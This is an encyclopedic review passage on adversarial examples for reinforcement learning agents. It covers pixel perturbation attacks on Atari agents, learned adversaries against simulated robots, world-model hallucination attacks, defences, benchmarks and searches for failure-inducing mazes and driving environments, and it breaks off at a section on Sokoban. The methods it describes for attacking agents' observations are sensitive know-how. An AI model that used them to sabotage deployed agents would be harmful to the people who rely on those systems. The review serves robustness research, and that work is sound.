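# Adversarial examples and success thresholds in reinforcement learning agents

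## Adversarial examples in image classification and what changes for an agent that acts

An adversarial example is an input that makes a machine learning system fail, usually one that somebody searched for deliberately. The term comes from work on image classifiers, neural networks that assign pictures labels such as "panda" or "stop sign". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his co-authors showed that changes too faint for a person to see could make an accurate classifier consistently mislabel pictures. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the name while helping to write the 2013 paper, and notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks slightly earlier that year.

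Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement learning agent acts. It makes a series of decisions, such as moves in a video game, steering commands for a robot or steps through a maze, and learns from rewards which decisions work well. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits Huang and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on such agents. They applied the image methods to agents more or less directly. Researchers still disagree about whether the definition of an adversarial example used for images also applies to agents.

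### The image definition

Take a picture u that a classifier labels correctly, and alter it slightly to get u′. Write h for the classifier, g for the true label (in practice, the label a person would give) and ‖u′ − u‖ for the distance between the two pictures. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the definition for two classes, and it extends to any number. The altered picture u′ is an adversarial example to u if:

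- ‖u′ − u‖ ≤ ε, so the pictures are close;
- g(u′) = g(u), so they have the same true label;
- h(u) = g(u) but h(u′) ≠ g(u′), so the classifier gets the original right and the altered version wrong.

The number ε is the attacker's budget, and all the changes that fit within it make up the perturbation set.

DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth and a second picture that looks the same to a person. A classifier labels the first "three-toed sloth" and the second "race car", both with more than 99% confidence. The two pictures differ by at most 0.0078 in any pixel. Researchers often put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a change of 0.031 on that scale as 8 parts in 256. If DeepMind used the same scale, 0.0078 is 2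 parts in 256, or about two steps of brightness on an ordinary screen.

Very small changes to a picture can change its label partly because a picture has so many pixels. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* makes the argument with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two labels by the sign of the total. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, every weight is +1 or −1, and some picture scores +50. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, to −50, and the label flips. Deep networks are not linear, so this example only suggests what may happen inside them.

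The same book separates adversarial examples from ordinary mistakes. A classifier can be right about every naturally occurring picture and still have adversarial examples, because no camera would produce them. They are photographs with a carefully chosen pattern of noise added.

Goodfellow explains that keeping the change small lets testers try a classifier on new pictures without having to label each one. Labelling is slow and expensive, but a new picture that is close enough to one with a known label can be given the same label. On this account, ε, the limit on the size of the change, should be as large as possible, provided that the true class stays the same. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the change has to be small so that nobody notices it. He also says that the field has no standard definition of an adversarial example, and favours a broader one that covers any input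 an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it is near a clean picture. His definition still requires an absolute standard of correct behaviour to measure the mistake against.

Some definitions of an adversarial example omit the true label. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes the search for one as finding the closest u′ for which h(u′) ≠ h(u). This omission is harmless for a classifier, because if the original answer was right and the true label has not changed, any different answer is wrong. For an agent, a different action is not necessarily wrong, and much of the later disagreement comes from this difference.

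### States, policies and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the standard terms. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment. The agent often receives only part of the state, called the *observation*. In a maze, for example, it might see only the corridor ahead, and the same view could occur in several places that each require a different move. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an *action* based on what it observes. A policy can be random, giving each action a probability. After each action, the state changes, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a numerical reward.

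One run from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit is an *episode*. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, so speed matters. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 at the end, so an agent that finishes in 15 steps gets a discounted total of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84.

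Two more terms concern the whole episode. The *situation*, x, is everything already in place when an episode starts, such as the layout of the maze and the agent's starting position. Murphy mentions video games that generate a new level at random for every episode; each level is then a new situation. The *goal-reaching probability*, p(x), is the chance that a given agent reaches its goal when it starts from x:

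p(x) = Pr(the agent reaches its goal | the episode starts from x)

The probability p(x) accounts for randomness in both the agent and the environment. If every episode counts as either a success or a failure, 1 − p(x) is the *failure probability*.

An agent's expected return equals its probability of reaching the goal when reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and there is no discount. Drake University's *RL value iteration* includes a textbook exercise with these rewards, in which a gambler has between 1 and 99 units of money and wants 100. If each bet wins with probability 0.4, a gambler who has 50 units and stakes them all on one bet has an expected return of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, which is also p(x), the probability of winning. With a discount, the two quantities can differ. Murphy's 15-step and 17-step agents may both reach the goal every time, with p(x)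 = 1, and still have different returns.

An image classifier can also be described in these terms, as an agent whose episodes last one step. The picture is the situation, the label is the action, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. This idea has practical uses. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) examines reinforcement learning as the main method for training image classifiers that resist attack. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, so p(x) is either 0 or 1. An adversarial example is a nearby picture where p(x) falls from 1 to 0, but this account becomes more complicated when episodes last longer than one step.

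### What changes when the system acts

| | Image classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | A true label for each picture | No label for each observation |
| Good answers | Usually one | Often several |
| After an error | Nothing further happens | The agent recovers, or the errors compound |
| Same input again | Same output | Possibly a different outcome |
| Success | Right or wrong | Often a matter of degree |
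| What an attacker can change | The picture | Observations, the environment or an opponent |

The missing label is the most basic of these differences. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that nobody tells an agent during training which action to take. It has to discover which actions earn reward. One could create labels afterwards by working out the best action in every state, and standard methods can do this for a small environment with known rules. But Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable" for an agent that sees only part of the state.

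Even a complete table of best actions could not serve the purpose that labels serve in classification, because several actions are often equally good. In an open room, an agent that has to go north and east can start with either, so switching from north to east may lose it nothing, whereas a classifier that switches from "sloth" to "race car" has gone from right to wrong. Inferior actions also differ a good deal in how bad they are. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a moment in an Atari game when the best action is to stay and shoot and the worst is to stay without shooting, which can get the agent killed. An attacker who only stops the agent from taking its best action may cause it to take one that falls between these two.

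A classifier's error on one picture has no effect on the next, but an agent's action changes the state and therefore what it observes next. Sometimes the agent has time to recover from a bad action. Lin and colleagues give an example from Pong. At step 25 of one episode, the ball is far from the paddle, and perturbing the agent's observation makes no difference to the reward. At step 84, the ball is close, and a small perturbation changes the agent's move from up to down, so it misses the ball.

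Lin and colleagues used this observation to design an attack that strikes only when the agent strongly prefers one action over another, on the theory that these are the moments that matter. In five Atari games, it reduced the agents' reward as much as an attack at every step, while striking about a quarter as often. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* concludes that the timing of an attack matters as much as its size. Pixel distance does not measure timing. In an episode of L steps, an attacker has 2^L ways to choose when to strike, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps, not counting the choice of what to do at each step.

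Errors can also accumulate over an agent's episode. A classifier with 99% accuracy mislabels one image in 100, but an agent with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error at each step has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving a 100-step episode. An attacker can also exploit the sequence of steps. In a second attack, Lin and colleagues altered a series of observations to lead agents to a state the attacker had chosen in advance, and succeeded more than 70% of the time.

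Randomness makes the word "fails" ambiguous. A classifier shown the altered sloth twice will answer "race car" both times, but an agent put in the same maze twice may find the goal only once. A single failed episode therefore proves only that p(x) is below 1, which is true of many agents in situations that nobody would call adversarial. How far below 1 is worrying presumably depends on the stakes. Kohli and colleagues argue that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable where a single mistake may have large consequences.

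A classifier's label is right or wrong, but many tasks give an agent a score, so Lin and colleagues measure an attack by how much it reduces the agent's reward rather than by whether the agent did something wrong. If a Pong agent normally wins 21–5 but wins 21–15 under attack, the attack cuts its winning margin by ten points, but the agent still wins. Classifying this episode as a success or a failure requires an *episode success criterion*, such as winning the game, reaching a minimum score or finishing within a time limit. The choice of criterion matters because the same episode can pass one and fail another.

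An attacker can change only the picture a classifier sees, but has more ways to interfere with an agent. Schott and colleagues distinguish changes to observations from changes to the environment's dynamics. Altering an observation leaves the true state alone, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes what the agent decides. A change in the dynamics, such as a slippery floor, alters where an action leads even if the agent acts exactly as it would have anyway. In a game, the attacker may be the other player. Each of these options has a different perturbation set, and it is much less clear what counts as a "small" change for a floor or an opponent than for pixels. Kohli and colleagues count failures that arise naturally, with no attacker, for instance because an agent generalises badly to a maze unlike those it trained on.

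### A changed action in a small grid

Changing an agent's action does not necessarily change the outcome. For example, an agent might start in the bottom-left corner of a nine-cell grid and have eight steps to reach the goal in the top-right corner.

```
.        .          goal
.        .          .
start    slippery   pit
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. Stepping into the pit ends the episode in failure. On the slippery cell the agent slides into the pit one time in ten, whichever move it tries, but elsewhere its moves always work. Its policy takes it right, up, right and up, across the slippery cell, so p(x) = 0.9. From any other cell mentioned below, it also takes a shortest safe route to the goal.

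Now let an attacker change exactly one action.

Attacks that change the same number of actions can have different effects on p(x). If the attacker changes the agent's first move from right to left, the agent bumps into the wall and loses one step, but it has plenty of time left and p(x) is still 0.9. If the attacker changes that move from right to up, the agent avoids the slippery cell and reaches the goal every time, so p(x) rises to 1. If the attacker instead waits until the agent is on the slippery cell and changes its move from up to right, the agent walks into the pit and p(x) falls to 0.

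Qiaoben and colleagues give an example of the middle case, in which interference helps the agent. They construct a gridworld with a reward of +1 in one cell and −1 in another. The best and worst routes both pass through the same cell and leave it by moving right. An attacker who tries to push the agent off its preferred action at every step makes it less likely to move right there, and so less likely to end up at −1. The most damaging attack leaves the agent alone at that cell and interferes later, so an attack that disturbs every decision can be weaker than one that disturbs fewer.

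A wrong label is enough to show that a classifier has failed. An agent has no such label, and a changed action is a poor substitute for one, so a definition of an adversarial example for an agent has to specify what counts as failure and who or what must cause it. Researchers have proposed four main definitions: a slightly altered observation that leads the agent to act differently or collect less reward; a situation in which p(x) falls below a chosen threshold; a situation where the agent fails but a better agent would have succeeded; and an opponent whose way of playing makes this particular agent lose.

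## The view that an adversarial example is a small change to what the agent observes

The oldest definition is almost the same as the one for image classifiers, with the observation in place of the image, the policy in place of the classifier, and a lower return in place of a wrong label. An adversarial example is an observation within distance ε of the true one that leads the agent to do worse. The task does not change, so in a maze, for example, the walls stay where they are and actions have the same effects.

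### The first attacks on game-playing agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took a standard attack on image classifiers and aimed it at agents playing four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, works out for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would push the classifier away from the right label, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. An agent has no right label, so Huang and colleagues used the agent's own preferred action instead, on the assumption that a well-trained agent usually prefers a good one. If u is the observation and J measures how far the policy is from choosing that action with certainty, the altered observation is

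u′ = u + ε · sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the pixels.

Huang and colleagues trained agents with three different algorithms and averaged each score over ten episodes. In many cases a budget of ε = 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness step on an ordinary screen, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record, so an attacker would need access to the numbers that go into the network. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the networks are fragile than that someone could sabotage a camera this way.

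They also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. Each observation consisted of four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 pixel values, so a change of 0.001 to each value adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 of them from black to white. In Pong, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one. For a given ε, these attacks did the most damage, although a person could see them. The changes an attacker may make depend on both ε and how distance is measured.

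### The formal version

Three years later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the idea its usual mathematical form, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task: a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues added an attacker who stands between the environment and the agent. Each step then goes as follows:

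1. The environment is in a true state s.
2. The attacker picks a false state ŝ from the perturbation set B(s), which contains the states that count as close to s.
3. The agent receives ŝ and chooses an action a with probability π(a|ŝ), where π is its policy.
4. The environment responds to a from the true state s, and the agent collects the reward it has really earned.

The attacker aims to minimise the agent's expected return. In the experiments, B(s) contained every ŝ that differed from s by at most ε in each coordinate.

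Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with a car that plans its route by GPS. A slightly wrong reading may cause the car to drive into a wall, even though the error moves neither the car nor the wall. The model limits how much the attacker can change the reading because the problem would be trivial if the attacker could send any reading. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the limit for the same reason, restricting the attacker to the kinds of changes that sensor errors could produce. *WMAttack* (2026), an automated search for attacks, also separates observation from environment, so the attacker can lower the return only by changing what the agent observes.

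This definition has three advantages. It covers sensor faults as well as attacks, since the worst error within ε is the same whatever causes it. It needs no table of correct actions, because the tester can run the same agent on the same task with and without the attack and use the unattacked run as the standard. It also turns the search for adversarial examples into an optimisation problem, with a quantity to minimise and a set to search.

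This view excludes failures that occur when the agent's observations are accurate. For example, an agent that sees an unfamiliar maze correctly but still gets lost has not encountered an adversarial example in this sense.

### Why the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem

The attack by Huang and colleagues steers the agent away from its preferred action at every step, regardless of what happens next. This can help the agent in the nine-cell grid described earlier, where its usual route crosses a slippery cell beside a pit. Suppose the attacker can change the agent's observation to show a cell next to its true one.

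If the agent is at the start and the attacker reports that it is on the slippery cell, the agent moves up, as it would from the slippery cell, and takes the safe route. If the attacker instead waits until the agent is on the slippery cell and then reports that it is still at the start, the agent moves right again and walks into the pit.

To find this plan, the attacker can work backwards. On the slippery cell, the true report leaves the agent a 0.9 chance of reaching the goal, and the false one leaves it none. Under attack, then, the slippery cell is worth 0 to the agent, and the attacker's best move at the start is to let it go there. Zhang and colleagues' general equation for the agent's value V under the best attack has the same structure:

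V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here P gives the probability of each next state s′, and R is the reward. The false state ŝ appears only in the policy, because the environment still responds to the true state.

Apart from the minimum, this is the equation for an ordinary reinforcement learning task. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. As long as the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) had reached the same conclusion, and described the earlier gradient attacks as first-order approximations to an optimal one. An attacker can therefore learn by trial and error, without access to the inside of the agent's network.

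Attackers trained in this way do much more damage. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested them on simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. Without an attack, a four-legged robot called Ant earned a reward of 5,687. With ε = 0.15, the strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268 by making the robot stop, and the learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot go the wrong way.

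Training an attacker is harder when the observations are pictures, because every possible altered picture is a separate "action". Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divided the work between a learned component that decides how the agent's behaviour should change and a calculation that finds pixel changes that would cause it. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they set ε at 0.0002, a twentieth of a brightness step. An attacker that learned to alter the pixels directly barely affected the agent, which still scored 20. The method of Huang and colleagues lowered the score to −10, and the divided method lowered it to −21.

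Even the best observation attack is weaker than direct control of the agent's actions, because the attacker can cause only actions that the policy would choose in some state in B(s). The attack in the grid works because the agent would move right from a cell next to the slippery one. If the agent also moved up from every neighbouring cell, no permitted report could send it into the pit.

The grid also shows that the weakness need not lie in a neural network. An agent that follows a simple table of moves could be fooled in the same way, because it chooses each move from the latest observation alone. If it remembered having just moved right, it could rule out still being at the start. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 in their own gridworld, where an agent without a neural network repeatedly walked into a trap under attack. A policy with memory, computed for the same attack, earned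 close to the full reward.

### Attacks with a goal of their own

A *targeted* attack succeeds when the agent does something specific that the attacker wants, rather than just scoring poorly. An early example was Lin and colleagues' attack, which led agents to a state the attacker had chosen. Russo and Proutiere point out that the attacker's reward can be almost any function of the true state and the agent's action, such as how much energy the agent wastes.

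Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, trained a second network to add small perturbations to each observation before it reached a Pong agent. The second network received a reward whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. The agent's own network did not change, but the combined system learned to pursue the new reward. Because a ball that crosses the opponent's line also wins the agent a point, the attack can succeed while the agent keeps winning, and a test that measures only whether return falls could miss it.

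Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, make the opposite complaint about return, that lowering it may not produce the harm an attacker wants. In their example, a robot collects coins near a bomb. Minimising its return steers it away from the coins, but an attacker who wants an explosion has to steer it into the bomb. *RAT* asks people to compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and say which is closer to what the attacker intends, which avoids having to write a reward for each kind of harm. It uses their answers to train a policy that behaves as intended, and then trains an attacker whose false observations make the victim act like that policy.

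A newer target is the *world model*, a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, which the agent can use to plan or train. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) altered a picture of the agent's real state until the network's internal description of it resembled that of a different, chosen state. They call this state hallucination. They then used the world model to score two plans, one suited to the real state and one to the false state, and counted the attack as a success if the plan for the false state scored higher. With changes limited to 16/255, or 16 brightness steps, the attack succeeded 90%, 63% and 77% of the time on three simulated control tasks. After they retrained the part of the network that processes the picture, the rates fell to 15%, 13% and 7%.

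Rathbun and colleagues also tried attacks with no particular target. These greatly reduced the success of every planner they tested, including one that largely withstood hallucination, but the attacker could not choose what the agent did instead.

### Defences and recent benchmarks

Training the agent on attacked observations, a defence also used for classifiers, worked badly in the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues. An ordinary Pong agent scored 21 without an attack and −21 under an attack with ε = 1/255. An agent trained with half its frames under attack also scored −21 under attack, and only about 10 without one. A penalty that discourages the policy from changing its action within B(s) worked better. The Pong agent trained with this penalty scored 21 with or without the attack.

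The penalty has some theoretical support. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much an attack can reduce an agent's return, based on how far it can shift the policy's action probabilities. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant in that limit to 2M/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest possible reward for one step. The limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000M, but the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200M, so the limit is informative only when the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than 0.01 on average. It gives a reason to expect the penalty to help but, unlike a certified bound for a particular network, guarantees little about any one agent.

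*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that stronger attacks have since beaten several of these defences. In Ant, for example, an agent trained with the 2020 penalty kept a return of 2,511 against the learned attacker of 2021, but the attack by Sun and colleagues reduced its return to −1,296 with the same ε.

Andam and colleagues therefore tested each defence on each task against 2,328 trained attackers, each with different settings, and ran every attacker for 1,000 episodes. The table compares the 2020 penalty with the best of their own methods on three simulated robots.

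| Robot | ε | Defence | Return without attack | Return under worst attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 2020 penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | Best new method | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4% |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2020 penalty | 3,555 | 1,129 | 68% |
| Hopper | 0.075 | Best new method | 2,617 | 1,487 | 43% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 2020 penalty | 6,129 | 401 | 93% |
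| Walker2d | 0.05 | Best new method | 5,585 | 4,644 | 17% |

The gain on Walker2d is very large, but agents on Hopper remain easy to attack. The figures also make each method look better than it typically is, because Andam and colleagues report its most robust agent. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 agents.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) offers a common benchmark covering 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with attack budgets (ε) from 0 to 0.05. An agent's score is the area under the curve of its return against ε, divided by the area for the same agent without attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the lowest score for an undefended agent was 0.59. Averaging the last three observations raised that score to 0.75.

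Some defences did more harm than the attacks. One detector, which replaces suspicious observations with the last one it did not flag, lowered another LunarLander agent's score from 0.79 to about −2. A third agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack with no defence at all. Mohan and colleagues do not regard this as robustness, since the agent was poor to begin with and the perturbations sometimes helped it by accident. An agent's own unattacked return is a convenient standard, but it is a low one if the agent is incompetent. The benchmark also includes only gradient attacks, not trained attackers, so a good score on it is fairly weak evidence of robustness.

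### The thresholds inside the definition

This definition doesn't require a cutoff for the probability of success below which an agent has failed, but it does depend on two other thresholds, and papers often give no reasons for them.

The budget, ε, limits how much the attacker can change an observation. For images, Goodfellow advised making ε as large as possible without changing the true class, and Rathbun and colleagues propose a similar rule for agents. They match every possible picture to the genuine observation it most resembles, and allow the attacker only changes that leave this match the same. An ideal observer could then always recover the true state. If any two genuine observations differ by at least some distance d, every ε up to d/2 satisfies this rule. The attack in the grid would break it, because the false report is an accurate report of another cell. A budget that is too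 large can make the task effectively unsolvable, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Researchers tend to reuse budgets from earlier work. Andam and colleagues used 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d, the same values as Zhang and colleagues in 2020, to keep their results comparable. These budgets do not carry over from one task to another. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies ε to the raw sensor values, which makes each budget specific to its environment. A budget of 0.05 would mean 5 centimetres for a position in metres and about 3 degrees for an angle in radians.

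Even within *RoAd-RL*, the meaning of ε depends on the type of agent. It limits the change to each number in the observation for agents with a fixed list of actions, and the length of the whole change for agents with continuous controls. LunarLander's observations have eight numbers, so the same ε allows a change up to √8, or about 2.8, times as long against the first type of agent as against the second.

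The other threshold is the fall in return that counts as a successful attack. Huang and colleagues report a "significant drop" without saying how large a drop is significant. Rathbun and colleagues set a threshold for one of their world models, where an episode succeeds if its return is at least 500. Under this rule, an attack that lowers an episode's return from 900 to 510 has no effect on the agent's success rate, while one that lowers it from 510 to 490 turns a success into a failure.

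Andam and colleagues also set a tolerance, but they use it in training. The goal is for the agent to lose less than a chosen share of its return under attack (10%, 20% or 50%). A trained agent can still exceed the tolerance, as the Hopper agent in the table did when it trained with a tolerance of 20% and lost 43%. A stricter tolerance did not reliably help. On HalfCheetah, one method kept a return of 4,680 under attack with a tolerance of 20%, but only 888 with 10%.

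Whether an agent counts as successful also depends on whether the threshold is relative or absolute. In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, one HalfCheetah agent's return fell from 3,632 to 3,028 under the strongest attack, and another's fell from 6,157 to 4,806. If the threshold allows a loss of up to 20%, the first agent passes and the second fails. If it requires a return of at least 4,000, the second agent passes and the first fails, even without an attack.

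An average return does not show how often an agent fails, whichever rule applies. Suppose a walking robot normally collects a return of 5,600 and averages about 4,650 under attack. It might walk a little more slowly in every episode, or it might walk normally in 83 episodes out of 100 and fall over at once in the other 17.

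## The view that an adversarial example is a situation where the agent will probably miss its goal

Counting failures distinguishes the two walking robots. If an episode counts as a success when the robot stays on its feet until the time limit, the robot that only walks more slowly reaches its goal with probability 1, while the one that falls over in 17 out of 100 episodes reaches it with probability 0.83.

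Some researchers build their definition of an adversarial example on this probability. A situation x is adversarial for an agent if

p(x) < τ

where τ, the *probability threshold*, is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. With τ = 0.9, the robot that sometimes falls over is in an adversarial situation and the slow one isn't.

The definition doesn't refer to an original input, so nobody has to find a clean version of a maze to compare with the one where the agent fails. It also doesn't limit distance or require an attacker. In the nine-cell grid, the agent's ordinary start has p(x) = 0.9, so it is adversarial at τ = 0.95 even without any interference.

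The tester still has to decide which situations are in scope, such as all the mazes that a certain program can generate or all the camera positions within a certain range. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines a failure probability for each starting situation in the same way, and draws its situations from the environment's ordinary distribution. Like ε in the observation view, the scope restricts which cases the tester considers, but it limits the kind of situation the agent may face rather than its distance from another situation.

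### Two thresholds in one definition

The episode success criterion decides whether a single episode counts as a success, and τ then applies to the probability of success.

Suppose that an agent in some maze finds the goal within 100 steps in 60% of its episodes, within 200 steps in 85%, and within 1,000 steps in 95%. The verdict on the maze then depends on both thresholds:

| Time limit | p(x) | Adversarial if τ = 0.5? | Adversarial if τ = 0.8? | Adversarial if τ = 0.9? |
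|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 200 steps | 0.85 | No | No | Yes |
| 1,000 steps | 0.95 | No | No | No |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows, so a claim that the maze is adversarial at τ = 0.8 means little without the time limit.

### Simple mazes that defeat a good navigator

The best-known study of this kind is *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues. Their agents had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze from a first-person view, and a program generated the layouts. Reinforcement learning agents had recently reached human-level performance on this task, averaged over many mazes.

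An average of this sort gives very little information about the worst mazes. If an agent finds the goal 99% of the time in 999 of every 1,000 mazes and never finds it in the remaining one, its average success rate is 98.9%, compared with 99% without the bad maze.

Ruderman and colleagues therefore searched for bad mazes by optimising the layout. Kohli and colleagues describe a search of this type that lowers the agent's expected reward without using gradients. Such a search can run the agent in a batch of candidate mazes, keep the mazes where it does worst, alter them slightly, and repeat. It doesn't need access to the inside of the agent's network, and it doesn't change the agent.

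Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, but the search showed that such mazes exist. In their chart of failure probabilities, most mazes are at the low end and a small fraction are close to 1. The chart also shows two routes, one where the agent gets through a complex maze and one where it fails to get through a very simple one.

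The researchers then removed walls from the mazes that the search had found. The failure probabilities stayed high even after many of the walls were gone. Removing a wall can't block a route, so if the goal was reachable before, it still is, and the shortest path to it can't get longer. The intricacy of the original layouts therefore can't fully explain the failures.

Mazes in which one agent failed tended to make other agents fail too, including agents with significantly different network architectures. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because p(x) is specific to one agent and could be quite different for another agent in the same maze. Ruderman and colleagues call some of these mazes surprisingly simple, which suggests that the agents fail because they share a weakness, perhaps from the mazes they trained on, rather than because the mazes are hard. They also ask whether the usual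 distribution of environments contains biases that a good average score would hide.

### Roads, race courses and camera angles

Two years later, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) applied a similar definition in *SADA* to simulated driving and drone racing, and to an object detector, which finds and labels things in pictures. They described each environment with a short list of numbers, such as the height of the camera or the shape of the race course, and let each vary within a fixed range. An environment was adversarial if the agent's score there was at or below a threshold that depended on the task.

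The object detector's score is its confidence in the correct label, with a threshold of 0.3. The car's score is the share of five routes it completes, with a threshold of 0.6. The drone's score is the percentage of gates it flies through, with a threshold of 70%.

These thresholds don't all have the same role. Each of the car's routes ends in success or failure, so the car's threshold is close to a probability threshold. The car fails the test if it completes three routes or fewer, and because its score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, any cutoff from 0.6 up to just below 0.8 would give the same result. The drone's threshold is more like an episode success criterion. A drone that flies through exactly 70% of the gates on every run fails the test, even though its performance is completely predictable.

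Hamdi and colleagues take the detector's threshold from an earlier study of attacks on detectors, and they give no reason in their main text for the other two thresholds.

Their search starts with random environments. For driving and racing, they ran the agent in 1,000 of them, kept the 100 with the lowest scores, and trained a neural network to generate more environments like those. They then added the generated environments to the pool and repeated the process. Each driving result took 15 minutes of simulation, so getting 1,000 results one after another would take 250 hours.

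The table gives the share of environments that were adversarial when they came from random sampling and when they came from the trained network.

| Task | Adversarial if | Random environments | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, average of 12 classes | Confidence is 0.3 or less | 45.7% | 80.5% |
| Driving in a straight line | Car completes 3 of 5 routes or fewer | 8% | 100% |
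| Driving with one turn | Same | 18% | 100% |
| Driving between two random points | Same | 48% | 100% |
| Drone course with 3 control points | Drone passes 70% of gates or fewer | 22% | 86% |
| Drone course with 4 control points | Same | 30% | 98% |
| Drone course with 5 control points | Same | 16% | 92% |

A search can find bad environments far more often than chance, and a simple search can be enough when there are only a few numbers to vary. The driving environments had three (the camera's height, its tilt and the weather), and a standard regression model that predicted the score from these also reached 100% on all three driving tasks.

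The results are also useful for diagnosis. The weather affected the car least, but slight changes in the camera's height and tilt affected it a lot. The driving network had trained with the camera in its default position, so it might fail in a taller vehicle. The drone failed on courses with very sharp turns. Courses with only three control points can't have turns that sharp, so the search put the gates very close together instead.

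A failure found in simulation may be caused by the simulator rather than the agent. Hamdi and colleagues checked this for the object detector by photographing a toy car under desk lamps, from one of the angles that had caused errors in simulation. The detector gave the photograph the same wrong label as the rendered image. They report no such check for the self-driving car or the drone.

Moving a camera changes only what the agent observes, so the observation view could in principle cover it. But tilting a camera shifts the whole picture and can change many pixels by a large amount, which would exceed the usual limits on perturbation size. Hamdi and colleagues argue that changes to viewpoint, lighting or street layout are more likely to occur naturally than carefully chosen pixel noise.

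The 48% in the table is awkward for the definition, though. The car failed the test in nearly half of the random environments when driving between two points. Calling all of these environments adversarial stretches the word, which normally suggests a weakness in a system that otherwise works. The definition could also require that the agent do well on average. The agents in the maze study would meet this condition, but the car probably would not, at least over the range of camera positions that Hamdi and colleagues chose.

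### Sokoban levels that are too long

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the level impossible to finish. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 board. It solved 99.3% of new levels of the same kind and 76.6% of a harder set.

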